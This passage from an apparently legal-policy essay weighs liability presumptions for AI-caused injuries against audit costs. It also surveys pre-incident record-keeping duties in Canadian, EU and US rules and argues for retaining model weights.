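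The presumption gives the manufacturer a reason to separate the 10 unrelated injuries from the other 15. Paying all 25 claims at €8,000 each would cost €200,000. Using the hours assumed earlier for loan decisions, replaying 25 accidents would take 280 hours, or €56,000 at €200 an hour. If the replays identify the 10 unrelated injuries, the total falls to €176,000, including the replays. Without the presumption, the manufacturer would gain nothing from this work and might prefer not to know which injuries were unrelated.

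I think the shift is fair when the defendant controls the logs and the software, as the mower's manufacturer does. It is harder to defend for a small company that supplied one component and never saw the logs. A manufacturer may also have to compensate the victim in full when a hacker contributed to the accident, and then try to recover the money from someone else. These cases are a reason to give suppliers access to evidence, but not to go back to making the injured person prove how a neural network works.

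### Duties that make later audits cheaper

Rules that apply before an incident can reduce the cost of a later audit for everyone. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. Under a guideline on model risk that takes effect on 1 May 2027, Canada's federal financial regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, document each model's data and limits, arrange independent reviews and monitor performance, including for models they buy from others. The inventory saves an investigator time in identifying which model refused an applicant.

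The amended AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model to have a written agreement with the supplier setting out the information, technical access and help it will receive. The supplier has the same duty, and either party can be fined for breaking it. This could help a bank that has the logs but not the model. Like the other high-risk duties, this duty does not apply to credit systems until December 2027.

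In the United States, some of these duties come from states and cities. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems, including data about individual applicants, for four years. An audit of group statistics may reveal a problem early, but California's rule would help a rejected candidate more, because it preserves the data needed to examine her case.

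Neither the EU's logging article nor California's rule expressly requires a company to keep the weights that produced each decision. Requiring lenders to store the weights of a model like Nubank's for as long as an applicant can sue would cost very little. An investigator could then rerun the original model instead of arguing about whether its replacement behaves the same way.
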